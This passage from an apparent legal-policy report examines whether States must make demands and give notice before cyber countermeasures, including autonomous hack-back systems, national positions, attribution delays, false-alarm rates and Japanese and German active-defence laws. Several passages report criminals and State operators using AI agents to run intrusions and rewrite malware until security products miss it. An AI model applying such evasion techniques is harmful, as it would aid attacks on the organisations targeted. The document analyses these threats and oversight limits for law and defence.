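| Cuba and Israel, 2026 | Not mentioned in their UN speeches | Not mentioned in their UN speeches | None stated |

Every government in the table that takes a position on notice of decision allows action without it in some circumstances. Sweden does the same for urgent measures, Denmark says that notice may not always be feasible in cyberspace, and Finland thinks some procedural rules may need adjusting. Most of these governments rely on urgency, so they are mainly confirming an exception that Article 52(2) already recognises. Britain, Costa Rica, Israel and Norway clearly go further, because their reasons could apply even when there is time to give notice.

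Other governments, including Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan and Poland, accept countermeasures without mentioning notice. In 2021, Russia listed the limits in Article 50, such as the ban on force, but left out Article 52. These omissions are hard to interpret. Germany and Japan had denied a strict duty to notify while the Commission was drafting the Articles, so their silence may be deliberate, but notice may also have been left out simply because the statements were short.

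### Who would waive the demand

In 2024 Dias counted at least five governments that would waive even the prior demand in exceptional cases: Britain, Costa Rica, Italy, Switzerland and the United States. Seven others (Denmark, Finland, France, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) expressly mention waiving only notice. The first five agree less than the count suggests.

The United States is the clearest on urgency. In 2021 it said that an injured State must generally call on the responsible State to stop, "unless urgent countermeasures are necessary" to preserve its rights. This applies the Article 52(2) exception to the demand to stop, which the Commission did not do. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, had described the demand as a general requirement without mentioning urgency, though he thought that whether a demand was sufficient should depend on the circumstances.

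Britain also mentioned the demand in 2021, when it said that States need not always give prior notice, "including by calling on the State responsible" to comply with the law. Dias groups Britain with governments that want an exception for urgent cases, but Britain's stated reason is that notice could expose sensitive capabilities and make the countermeasure less effective. Costa Rica lists the demand, the notice and the offer to negotiate, but says none of them is required when compliance would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure.

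The positions of Italy and Switzerland are less clear. Each describes the demand and the notice together, with an exception when the State must act immediately to enforce its rights and prevent further damage. Dias reads the exception as covering both steps, which is the natural reading. But the Netherlands had used almost the same words in 2019 to excuse only the notice. If the Italian and Swiss drafters were following the Dutch text, they may also have meant to excuse only the notice.

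That leaves three governments that clearly waive the demand, each for a different reason. Austria and the Czech Republic, by contrast, require the demand and make an exception only for the notice.

Some of Dias's seven States might join the first group if pressed. Norway wants the injured State to report both the violation and its intention to act, but also allows countermeasures "without prior notification", which could waive both reports. Roguski thought Israel might also be denying that a demand is required, although its 2020 statement refers only to notifying the other State of a countermeasure.

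### Why the difference matters for an automatic response

If State A holds the Austrian view, it may not let its system disable the server after twenty seconds, even to prevent serious damage, because in version one it has never complained to State B. If A holds the American view, it can argue that it need not make a demand or give notice because of the six-minute deadline. A court would apply customary law rather than A's own policy, but B would find it awkward to complain about a missing demand if B had published the American view itself.

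The disagreement matters much less in version two, because the earlier condemnation may count as the demand. Most governments that discuss notice of a decision to act would not require it in an urgent case.

The British and Costa Rican exceptions are harder to apply to software. Under Britain's exception, a decision to act without notice must be necessary and proportionate "in the circumstances", so permanently setting software to give no notice would not be enough. Costa Rica's test also depends on how a demand would have affected the particular measure.

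No government in CCDCOE's collection mentions a response that starts without a human decision, and neither does Colombia in its 2025 position. No published State position appears to address automation and notice together, but several governments have made points relevant to the combination.

States disagree about what the speed of cyber events means for notice. Israel argued in 2020 that these events can move too fast for advance notice to be practical. Brazil warned in 2021 that this speed brings a high risk of escalation, and a risk of hitting innocent States that an attacker has framed. Both arguments apply more strongly to a system that responds in twenty seconds.

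Austria considers that the law of State responsibility cannot justify preventive measures taken before a wrongful act, such as exploiting vulnerabilities in another State's networks or planting "logic bombs" (hidden code that causes damage when a set condition occurs) there. If A can disable the server within twenty seconds only because it broke in months earlier, A may have committed a breach before the attack began, and no later demand would excuse that breach.

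Colombia wants a State to take "all necessary actions" to identify the origin of an operation before it uses countermeasures. This would be difficult for an autonomous system in a new dispute, unless it already had strong evidence about who was behind the operation.

New Zealand's 2025 position may help A the most, because A might not need to justify its response as a countermeasure. According to CADE, New Zealand holds that territorial sovereignty does not prohibit necessary defensive measures against malicious cyber actors if the destructive effects are minimal. On that view, A might not have to send B a demand or a notice before briefly disconnecting the server. South Korea, by contrast, regards unauthorised access as a violation of sovereignty, though Shin (2025) notes in *National Position of the Republic of Korea* that the country has not said whether such a violation is serious enough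 to justify countermeasures.

### Whether these statements amount to custom

Shin counts thirty-three national statements published by July 2025. In her view, they can speed up the formation of customary international law, which otherwise takes decades or centuries. But they only record how a government interprets the law and intends to apply it, and the government may act differently when attacked. The States that have published them are a small minority of the UN's 193 members.

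*Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities* adds that most of the States with detailed positions were Western, and that its author knew of no detailed position from an African State. The group has since grown. The European Union told the United Nations in 2026 that more than 100 States had published positions, individually or collectively. That total includes States covered by the African Union's common position and by the EU's declaration, which the EU describes as non-exhaustive. A State that has joined a group text may not have taken a view on notice.

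Few governments have objected to the American and British statements, and supporters of a cyber exception could cite this in reply. Brazil rejected this kind of argument at the same meeting, saying that nobody should treat the absence of a formal protest as acquiescence. Kiribati gave a practical reason to agree. It had sent three people, and the official who would draft its national position "must do everything else" as well. Silence from a government in that position is weak evidence of what it thinks the law is.

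Israel argued more broadly in 2026 that rules from physical settings do not automatically apply in cyberspace, particularly when the practice behind them concerned a specific kind of activity. If that is right, the dam and air-route cases may not establish a duty to make a demand before a cyber countermeasure. But the right to take countermeasures comes from the same body of practice, so a State that claims the right in cyberspace without the duty needs evidence for treating them differently. Israel also urged caution in claiming that a disputed position is already law, and that caution applies to new exceptions too.

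Brazil raised broader doubts in 2021, saying that the Commission's provisions on countermeasures went beyond existing custom and that States disagree about when countermeasures are lawful at all. These doubts weaken the case for a duty of notice, but they do not help A, which needs a right to take countermeasures before it can argue about the conditions on that right.

On this evidence, customary law probably still requires a State to make a demand before taking a cyber countermeasure. The International Court stated the rule in general terms, and three to five governments, giving different reasons, are too few to have created an exception. The evidence for an absolute duty to give notice of the decision to take countermeasures is much weaker, because many governments would excuse States from it in an emergency. It is unclear whether the need for secrecy alone is a sufficient excuse.

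### What States have done

Governments rarely explain the legal basis for their cyber operations, which limits how far their conduct can fill the gaps in their statements. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), the Israeli legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven cases that followed the first Tallinn Manual of 2013. They doubted that States were ready to accept the Manual's rules and found that some governments were more interested than others in making the law more certain. The study predates most of the national positions in the table, but it shows how little legal explanation accompanied the major incidents of those years.

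In 2014, the United States blamed North Korea for a cyberattack on Sony Pictures, and President Obama publicly promised a proportionate response at a time and place of America's choosing. North Korea's internet connections failed a few days later, but the United States did not publicly claim responsibility. In January 2015, it announced new sanctions. By accusing North Korea and warning of a response, Obama did part of what a notice should do. But he did not call the response a countermeasure, and financial sanctions may not need to be justified as one.

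In a later American operation, US Cyber Command sent individual Russian operatives messages warning that it had identified them, the *New York Times* reported in October 2018. The *Washington Post* reported the following year that the command had also cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran online influence campaigns, on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. The messages were not demands to the Russian government, and the United States did not publicly describe the operation as a countermeasure.

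Costa Rica's response to the 2022 ransomware attacks is not an example either. The country declared a national emergency and asked Microsoft and several governments for technical help. Dias reports that Europol and the German, Dutch and American authorities shut down one of the attackers in January 2023. That was police action against criminals, and Dias finds it unclear what measures anyone took against a State.

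There appears to be no public case of a government calling a cyber operation a countermeasure and notifying the responsible State beforehand. Dias says governments rarely call their actions countermeasures in any field. She gives the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument as an exception, but that law concerns economic pressure, where officials usually have time to send written notice.

In 2020, the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, gave one reason for the lack of examples of cyber countermeasures. He said the Defense Department often has to respond before it can tell whether an operation is unlawful and which State is responsible. In those cases, which he believed were common, countermeasures "would not be available". Many American operations must therefore rest on some other legal basis, so they are not evidence that States may take countermeasures without notice.

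Secret operations are also weak evidence of what the law requires. If State A disables a server and never admits it, State B may not know whom to blame, and other governments cannot accept or reject A's legal argument because A has not made one. A may think that its operation breached no duty, or it may know that it broke the law and hope to avoid discovery.

The lack of a public notice does not prove that a State gave none, because governments may have made demands that never became public. The United States complained to Moscow through a private channel in October 2016, and the public learned the details from a newspaper. A secret record of a demand could help the State that made it defend itself in court, but it cannot help form a general rule while other States do not know that it exists.

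### What would settle the point

One well-documented case would be more informative than another dozen general statements. The injured State would have to admit the operation, call it a countermeasure, and say whether it had made a demand and why it had or had not given notice. Other States' reactions would matter just as much. If the responsible State complained only about the damage, and other governments accepted that no demand was necessary, the case would support an exception. Several such cases from different regions could change the law. If governments instead protested that no demand had been made, they would strengthen the existing rule.

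An international court could settle the question sooner if it had to decide whether urgency excuses the demand. It would still look for evidence of what States accept as law, so governments have reason to write more precise positions now. They should address the demand and the notice separately, and say whether a warning issued before an attack can satisfy either duty. Britain has already said that a pattern of very short cyber operations may together form one wrongful act. It could also say whether one demand covers the whole pattern.

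The revision of the Tallinn Manual may help to organise this material. CCDCOE began the project in 2021 and planned to spend five years on it, taking account of the positions that States had published since the second edition. Its experts can compare those positions and identify where States disagree about the demand. Their conclusions will still be expert opinion and cannot create an exception that States have not accepted.

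The UN talks have not reached this level of detail. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, report that a group of government experts agreed in 2013 that international law applies to States' use of digital technologies. The group that met in 2016 and 2017 failed to reach consensus, partly because its members disagreed about how the law applies. Cuba objected at the time to a draft paragraph that it thought would legitimise unilateral punitive action. In the working group that met from 2021 to 2025, some States wanted to apply existing law, while others wanted new binding rules.

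States were still divided over new binding rules at the United Nations in 2026. China, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela favoured them, and France called the idea a secondary matter. A treaty could set a notice period and define an emergency, but only for the States that joined it, and the two sides have not yet agreed to negotiate one.

A group of thirty-three States asked the Global Mechanism to discuss State responsibility as one of five priority topics, and many delegations wanted to work through realistic scenarios. In a case like the server in State B, they would have to say whether a State with six minutes left must still make a demand. At the 2026 session, Austria, Britain, Canada, Costa Rica, France, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland spoke about international law, but none mentioned notice before countermeasures.

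New national papers may bring answers sooner. Estonia is reviewing its position for the third time, and Mauritius is waiting for approval to publish its first. Italy planned to update its 2021 paper during 2026. One sentence in that update could clarify whether Italy's exception for immediate action covers the demand as well as the notice.

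## Whether there is time for notice and whether a machine can judge that there is not

State A has six minutes in the server example. How much time a real attack leaves a State depends on who the attacker is and how early the State notices the intrusion. When time is that short, a person or a system still has to recognise that the State cannot safely wait.

### How fast intruders move

An intruder who has broken into one computer usually has to reach others before doing much harm. Security companies call the time between the break-in and the move to a second computer the breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026) found that it averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, and that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

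Criminals often divide the work of an attack, with one group breaking in and another using the access to steal data or deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on figures from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins, reports that the median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so access changes hands almost at once, but the victim may still have hours before any damage.

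AI agents have shortened whole operations as well as single steps. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which a person set the objectives and AI agents did most of the hacking. The attack took the agents less than ten hours, and Unit 42, which investigates incidents for the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimates that people would have needed about two weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case the company investigated in which criminals using its Claude models went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five AI-assisted attacks confirmed by Switzerland were successful, including two against critical infrastructure.

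The shortest of these times come from criminals, but A can take countermeasures only against a State. The law of countermeasures therefore does not help A against most of the fastest attackers on record, unless a State directed them or knowingly let them operate.

Three hours, or ten, is also long enough to send a demand and perhaps to get an answer. A loses that time if it discovers the attack late. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, organisations found the first evidence themselves only 52% of the time and otherwise learned of it from somebody else. A could therefore well face a six-minute deadline in an attack that began the previous evening. It would then be short of time because it failed to notice the intruder. A faster counter-attack is one remedy. Another is better detection, which would give A time for a demand as well as for defence.

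### A short strike inside a long campaign

Cyber spies move much more slowly than cyber thieves. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days between break-in and discovery for cyber espionage, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM back door, which runs on network equipment that ordinary security software does not monitor, stayed for nearly 400 days.

Destructive attacks by States can take weeks to prepare but only hours to cause damage. NotPetya, the malware that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017, crippled companies around the world within hours, but its operators had planted a back door in the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program weeks earlier. A victim that looked only at the last day would have seen an emergency with no time for notice, although the operation had been under way since the spring.

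The 122 days count the time before anyone discovered the intruder, and A cannot complain about something it has not noticed. They are therefore misleading as support for the strict view, even though they seem to show that a State could make its demand during the months of preparation and leave the automatic response for the final minutes.

A can make a demand earlier when it discovers one part of a campaign and the rest continues. Anthropic tracked a Russian espionage operator that targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of drone components. A government that found this operator in its foreign ministry could have made a demand that also covered its defence ministry, so that the demand was already in place before the next intrusion.

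The same case shows how hard it may be to match a new intrusion to an old complaint. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer did. If A's system identifies the campaign by its code, it may not be able to link an intrusion in April to a demand made in March. The system would have to rely on something harder to change, such as the choice of targets.

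Most scholars regard peacetime espionage as lawful in itself, so on their view a State that finds spies in its network may have no breach to complain about until the spies start deleting data. The months of preparation would then give the State warning but no basis for a demand. France and other States that treat any unauthorised entry as a breach of sovereignty could complain on the first day. A State that wants to use an automatic response therefore has a practical reason to adopt this stricter view, although other governments could then hold its own spies to it.

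### How long it takes to name a State

Governments have taken much longer to say publicly who was responsible for an attack than to detect it. Stroppa records when Western governments and organisations blamed Russia for the attack on Viasat's satellite network and Iran for the attack on Albania.

| Operation | Date of attack | Public attribution | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, by Britain and the United States | About seven and a half months |
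| Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022, by the European Union and the United States | About eleven weeks |
| Albanian government systems | Mid-July 2022 | 7 September 2022, by the United States | About eight weeks |

The intervals are longer than the governments took to reach a conclusion. A government may know who the attacker is for weeks before naming it, while it consults allies, protects its sources or waits for a useful moment. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya only four days after the attack. A country attacked during a long-running conflict usually has a good idea of who is responsible. Timing can also suggest the attacker, as when Viasat's network went down about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion.

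Even four days is far longer than six minutes. Urgency may excuse A from announcing its decision, but it does not excuse A from identifying the responsible State. In a new dispute, A would probably not know which State to notify even if it had an hour to write the notice. Lawyers who defend automatic countermeasures on grounds of urgency are focusing on notice, which is an easier problem for A than attribution.

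If an intrusion is part of a known campaign, A can do most of this work in advance. Its investigators may have spent three months establishing that B's military runs a group of servers. The system then only has to establish that today's intrusion comes from those servers, which it might do in seconds.

### What somebody has to judge

Stroppa concluded in 2023 that autonomous systems lacked the situational awareness and judgement to take lawful countermeasures. Her conclusion covers several judgements, some of which are much easier to settle in advance than others.

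The first question is whether a breach has occurred. The system can detect somebody copying or deleting files, but whether that is unlawful depends on the obligations one State owes another. A's lawyers can settle part of this beforehand, for example by deciding that permanently disabling computers in the tax network counts as a breach. The system can detect that effect directly because it happens on A's own equipment.

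Identifying the responsible State is harder because it often depends on who the attackers are and whose orders they follow. As Schmitt explains, a State is responsible for what its armed forces and intelligence agencies do, and for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not responsible for patriotic hackers who act on their own. Two groups could use identical malware from the same city, and B would be responsible only for the one that takes orders from its government, but network traffic rarely contains those orders.

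The system must also determine that A would lose its rights by waiting. To do that, it must forecast when the damage will happen, whether the defences inside the network will hold, and what B would do if A warned it. Stroppa, discussing self-defence, doubts that software could find the "last feasible window of opportunity", the latest moment at which a State can still protect itself.

The server example depends on that moment and assumes that the system can predict it to the second. Suppose instead that the system predicts damage in six minutes, but the true figure could be anywhere between two and twenty. A cautious designer would have the system act before two minutes had passed. A less certain forecast therefore makes the system act earlier and gives B less time to respond, even though in many cases there was plenty of time.

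Proportionality requires comparing unlike harms, such as three days without a tax office and an hour without a server that also carries a hospital's email. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues from the Air Services award that a State should get some latitude, because an exact standard would push it towards responses too weak to work. But he adds that a countermeasure should not damage an interest markedly more important than the one the original breach harmed. An autonomous system can respect that limit only if it has information about who else relies on the server and for what.

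A temporary measure can do lasting harm. Margulies considers flooding a network with traffic, which usually destroys nothing and ends when the sender stops. But if the flood slows a financial network, investors may miss trades they cannot get back.

He wants States to avoid such surprises by mapping an adversary's networks before any attack. He cites the Tallinn Manual, whose experts expect a "full assessment", including a map of the target, before a countermeasure. This is sound advice, but Austria's objection to preventive intrusions would apply if the mapping involves breaking in.

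Finally, A has to stop its countermeasure once B has complied. Stroppa doubts that a system could decide when to suspend or end a countermeasure, and the attack that Unit 42 investigated supports that doubt. The attacker's agents had set up several overlapping ways back into the network, using stolen keys, cloud accounts and automatic restarts. When such an attack goes quiet, A's system cannot easily tell whether B has ended it or the intruder is waiting. A can ask B's government, which may know. The decision is rarely urgent, so there is little reason to automate it.

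### What has changed since 2023

Stroppa said only that systems "currently" lacked these abilities, and some of her reasons have become less convincing. The agents in Unit 42's case mapped an unfamiliar company's internal systems, searched its code for passwords, took over its most powerful accounts, and changed their plans as they went. If software can do this for an attacker, it can presumably help a defender work out what a foreign server runs and what would fail if somebody disconnected it. The doubt about whether systems can foresee the effects of their actions is therefore considerably weaker than it was three years ago.

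Attribution has not become easier in the same way, and AI has made part of it harder. Investigators used to treat a skilful operation as a sign that a government was behind it, but Anthropic says this no longer works reliably. Over the same months, the company found a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a State espionage operator each running campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier, that work would have needed many skilled people. A system trained on older cases might easily mistake a capable criminal for B's intelligence service.

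Attackers also continue to use other people's equipment. The Russian operator compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. A criminal group used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. In Unit 42's case, the intruder used the victim's own AI service for the next stage of the attack. The server in State B could likewise belong to a victim.

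Even a well-placed investigator may need days to establish the extent of an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that the company took ten days to map the full extent of a 2025 campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic could examine the accounts the attackers used to give Claude its tasks, but a government defending its tax office normally could not.

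Better models will probably shorten this work too. But some relevant facts are not in any computer that A's system can reach, such as whether B's defence minister approved the operation, or whether B's ambassador promised that morning to end it. Officials who know these facts can supply them.

### An illustration of false alarms

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the alerts it flags. Suppose, using invented figures, that A's network produces 10,000 alerts in a week and 10 of them come from operations by foreign States. The detector catches 99% of those operations and wrongly flags 1% of the other alerts.

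| | Number of alerts | Share flagged | Alerts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| State operations | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Everything else | 9,990 | 1% | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 109.8 |

Each week the detector flags about 110 alerts, of which only about 10 (9%) are State operations. If each flag triggered a hack-back, A would carry out about 100 weekly operations in response to alerts that no State had caused.

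For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. The false alarms come from the huge number of alerts that don't come from real operations. Catching more of the real operations would barely raise that share, because the detector already finds almost all of them.

Margulies recommends that an autonomous system rely on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor, with another system monitoring the main one. If a second detector had the same accuracy and made entirely unrelated mistakes, it would pass only one of the 100 false flags, and about 91% of the remaining flags would be real. But it is hard to ensure that the mistakes are unrelated. If an attacker forges evidence against B well enough to fool one system, a second system that reads the same evidence may be fooled too.

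The figures change most when the campaign is already known. Suppose A's investigators have identified the attackers' servers, and 50 of the 100 alerts involving those servers are real operations by B. The original detector would then flag about 50 alerts, and 99% of those flags would be correct. The investigation that lets A address a demand to B also makes the detector's flags far more likely to be correct, so the case for an automatic response is strongest when A has already had time to complain to B.

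Even a correct flag establishes only that some State is behind the operation. If a system were right 95% of the time on each of the five judgements, and its errors were unrelated, it would get all five right in about 77% of cases.

### Who answers for a mistake

When a system makes a mistake, the State that chose to use it is still responsible. Schmitt argues that autonomy does not break the connection between the State and what the system does, because people program these systems and decide to use them. If a military unit launches an autonomous tool, the operation is legally the State's act, whether or not the unit could have predicted the result.

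Good intentions also do little to excuse a state whose countermeasure harms a third state. In Schmitt's example, State A's countermeasure against State B spreads to State C and permanently disables equipment there. A has wronged C even if it meant C no harm and had a lawful reason to act against B.

A reasonable mistake about the facts is a harder case. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts would still have A bear the risk of being wrong, because they wanted to keep countermeasures from multiplying and worried that even a measure meant to restore lawful relations could escalate a dispute. They were more lenient about such mistakes in self-defence, because a State that fails to respond to an armed attack may suffer extremely serious harm.

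The minority who would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake thought that States must be able to defend themselves against hostile cyber operations, whether or not these amount to armed attacks. Their position has some precedent, since human rights law and the law of armed conflict both excuse certain honest and reasonable mistakes.

Schmitt replies that if the law excused A's mistake, B would have to bear the cost of damage it had done nothing to deserve, because a State owes reparation only for a wrongful act.

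The minority's view would also be difficult to apply to an automatic response. When the system disabled the server, no official held any belief about B. A could point only to an earlier belief that the system was reliable enough to act alone. That belief might be reasonable for a system limited to known servers in a known campaign, but not for the detector in the illustration, whose flags are wrong ten times out of eleven.

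Margulies would give a State some protection if it had taken every feasible precaution beforehand. He accepts that a separate duty to take precautions before a countermeasure is partly his proposal for what the law should be, but he thinks precautions already count as evidence that a State acted proportionately. On that view, A could cite its precautions to defend a response that did somewhat more damage than it expected, but they would not help much if it had attacked the wrong country.

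### Making the judgements in advance

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that, before switching a system on, operators list the actions it may take and the equipment it must never alter by itself, such as the relays that protect a power station. The system also needs a safe state to fall back on if its sensors fail or its confidence drops. Their proposal concerns critical infrastructure, but government lawyers could use the same method for countermeasures. They could list the networks whose loss would be serious, the effects that count as a breach, the States that have already received a demand, and the responses that A can reverse.

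Such rules work best for facts that stay the same from one month to the next. A list written in advance can include A's demand to B in March, but not B's arrest of the hackers on the morning of the next attack. Lawyers who approve a rule also approve all its future applications, most of which they have not imagined. They should test the rule against past incidents, including false alarms, and reject it if it would have led to a strike on the wrong country.

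### Human approval above a threshold

The duty to involve a person or reduce the system's powers when an action affects somebody else's network, which any hack-back would trigger, is one of four limits that Yazdinejad and colleagues propose. The system reaches a limit when:

- the time for which the system has acted alone exceeds *T*
- its confidence falls below *τC*
- the risk exceeds *τR*
- the effect on outsiders exceeds *τX*

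The confidence limit is the weakest of the four, because the confidence figure may come from the system whose judgement is in doubt. Margulies describes the reasoning of autonomous systems as "brittle", meaning that a small change in the input can change the result arbitrarily. An attacker who knows this can try to lay a false trail that the system will accept with high confidence.

Human approval can also fail, because officials may overestimate how accurate the machine is. Margulies warns of this tendency, called automation bias. An official who receives 110 requests in a week, each with a countdown, may start approving them by habit. The system should therefore show the official the evidence for and against its conclusion, and do nothing outside A's network if nobody answers. Its operators should also count how often it requests approval unnecessarily and how often it fails to request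 it when it should. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose both measures to test whether the limits are right.

Judging by the speed figures, whether this arrangement could work depends on the time available. With half an hour, a duty officer can read a summary, consult a lawyer and send B a demand. With six minutes, the officer can do this only if the file on B is already complete. With 27 seconds, approval would be meaningless, and A would do better to rely on isolating its own machines.

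### Time limits and records

The response needs a time limit even more than the permission to act does. A could program its system to disconnect B's server for one hour and then restore the connection unless an official extends the measure. This takes most of the decision about when to stop away from the machine. If A had made a mistake, B would also recover its server fairly soon, although disconnecting it for that hour would still be a breach. However, the attack may start again when the hour ends.

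Records matter because nobody can follow the system's reasoning as it happens. Yazdinejad and colleagues want each log to link the original event to the data the system used, its assessment and its action. The log should also record which versions of the model and the rules were running, and operators should protect it cryptographically so outsiders can check that nobody has altered it.

A would need to keep these records for longer than many organisations do. Kutscher points out that companies often delete logs after 90 days, so they can't see how an intruder who stayed for 400 days first got in. A government that did the same might be unable to show that today's intrusion belonged to the campaign it complained about last year. A would want evidence to show a court, or to persuade B that its response was lawful, even though France, Britain and the United States maintain, according to Stroppa,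 that they have no duty to disclose the evidence behind an attribution.

Logs cannot prevent the first mistake, but Margulies adds two duties that would make them more useful. A State should help to repair the damage its response has caused, including in third countries, for instance by supplying a software patch. It should also regularly review how its systems perform in use. State A could compare the States to which its system attributed attacks with those its investigators later identified, and withdraw the system's authority to act abroad if the two often differed.

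## What national laws require before and after an active cyber operation

A government that wants a person to approve each hack-back can copy existing procedures. Japan, Germany and the United States adopted new rules for active cyber operations in 2025 or 2026, and the United States has long required reports to Congress. Under these rules, officials answer to their own ministers, courts and legislators, and sometimes to the owner of the machine they entered, but they rarely have to tell anyone in the State where the machine is located.

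### Japan's access and neutralisation measures

Japan's parliament passed its active cyber defence legislation in May 2025. The powers to act against attacking servers took effect on 1 October 2026, as the web developer Jxck (2026) explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*. Officials call such action "access and neutralisation". In a typical operation, described by the National Cybersecurity Office (2025) in *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について*, an officer logs in to the server remotely, for instance through a flaw in its software, and checks which programs are running. The officer then stops or deletes the attack program, or changes the settings to lock the attacker out.

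Japan's main rules are in a new Article 6-2 of its law on police duties. The article is set out in the Cabinet Secretariat's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, the bill that adapted existing statutes to the new system. A specially designated police officer may act after finding traffic or files that an attacker is using or appears to be using, if the need is urgent because serious harm to people or property is likely otherwise. The officer can order the server's administrator to deal with the problem or can deal with it directly.

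If the server seems to be abroad, only officers of the National Police Agency may act, and they must consult the Foreign Minister first. They must also get approval from an independent commission before the operation, and they attach the result of the consultation to their request. Afterwards they must notify the server's administrator of the operation without delay, unless this would hamper the defence or they cannot locate the administrator. This procedure will probably apply in most cases, since the National Cybersecurity Office reports that 99.4% of the attack traffic police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses.

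An officer may skip the commission's approval when there is no time to get it. The law gives the example of a machine that is already sending attack traffic to an important computer and causing or threatening serious disruption. The officer must then promptly inform the commission, which checks whether the operation was proper and can recommend changes. The police must still consult the Foreign Minister beforehand, even during an attack.

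If State A had this law, its police could disable the server in B within six minutes only if they reached the Foreign Minister's staff in that time or had consulted them earlier. Article 6-2 sets no minimum length for the consultation. In version two of the example, the police could plausibly consult the minister about the known campaign in advance, but it is less clear that that consultation would cover a server they had not yet identified.

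The Foreign Minister checks that the operation complies with international law. The National Cybersecurity Office expects that the government will rely on a justification such as necessity if an operation would violate another State's sovereignty. A plea of necessity requires no prior demand, but if police conducted these operations regularly, the government would rely on the plea routinely, as Lahmann fears.

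The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, can take the same measures on the Prime Minister's orders. The Prime Minister can give the order only if a highly organised attack from abroad threatens national security, the military's special skills or information are indispensable, and the body that supervises the police requests or agrees to the operation. The Prime Minister names the attack, the computers to protect, the measures and the period. The order can also cover further attacks of the same kind by the same attacker, which comes closer than any of the other laws to approving responses to a whole campaign in advance. The troops must still consult the Foreign Minister and get the commission's approval, with the same exception for urgent cases.

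Article 6-2 gives the power of neutralisation to an officer who has recognised a particular threat and acts under the police chief's command. It does not expressly forbid automation, but its wording is hard to reconcile with a system that acts before any officer knows of the attack. The same legislation expressly provides for software to filter communications data without any person seeing it. Parliament therefore considered automation, but wrote no similar provision for neutralisation. The natural reading is that software may find the server and prepare the operation, while an officer decides whether to go ahead.

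The commission must report to parliament how many requests it received, how many it approved, and how often officers acted before they informed the commission. If officers acted first in most cases, the urgent exception will have become the normal procedure.

### Germany's new police powers

The Bundestag adopted Germany's cyber security law on 12 November 2026, according to the news report *Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, then approved it (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026). Daniela Ludwig, a junior minister at the Interior Ministry, argued that prevention was no longer enough, partly because AI makes weaknesses easier to find and attack (Schebitz, *Aktive Cyberabwehr*, 2026).

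The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), lets the cyber security agency, the BSI, order more kinds of internet company to redirect harmful traffic. It gives the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police the power to enter an attacking machine and read, delete or change data there. The bill dates from June, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

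The Federal Police can also ban the operation of a dangerous system, or block and redirect its traffic. They may do most of this without the owner's knowledge and even if it unavoidably affects third parties. When they enter a machine they must, as far as technically possible, limit themselves to data connected with the attack and undo their changes at the end. The duty to undo changes resembles the rule that a countermeasure should be reversible where possible.

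The police need a court order for these intrusions only when they enter a private system without consent in a way that lets them collect data. One example of such a system is a home computer whose contents would reveal much about its owner's life. The police must also show an urgent danger to an important interest, such as the security of the country or the systems of a large number of people. In an emergency, senior police officials can issue the order themselves, but they must seek the court's decision immediately, and the order lapses if the court does not confirm it within three days.

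An attacker's rented server would usually not count as a private system in this sense, so the police could delete the malware on it without going to court. In a case like the server in State B, the German rules therefore allow faster action than the Japanese ones. The section on the Federal Police does not require them to consult the Foreign Office either. It does add the machine's owner to the people they must notify about covert measures, normally afterwards. The police can order a provider to keep an operation secret, but they need a court's consent to extend the order beyond twelve months after the operation ends.

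The bill gives these powers to the Federal Police as an authority and does not require an officer to make each decision. Where a court order is necessary, a judge or a senior official has to consider the case. In other cases, general law determines whether a decision can be automated. German authorities may issue a fully automated administrative decision only if another law allows it and they have no discretion, but the bill gives the police discretion over whether to act. An automatic ban on operating a server would therefore probably be unlawful. This rule may not apply to deleting malware, which is a practical step rather than a formal decision.

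The Bundestag's research service (2026) discusses the further questions raised by operations abroad in a paper on the bill. Besides international law, it considers Article 26 of the German constitution, which forbids acts intended to disturb peaceful relations between nations. A police operation that removes malware is far from the aggression the article was mainly written to prevent, but a legal power to enter a server does not settle whether that power covers servers in other countries.

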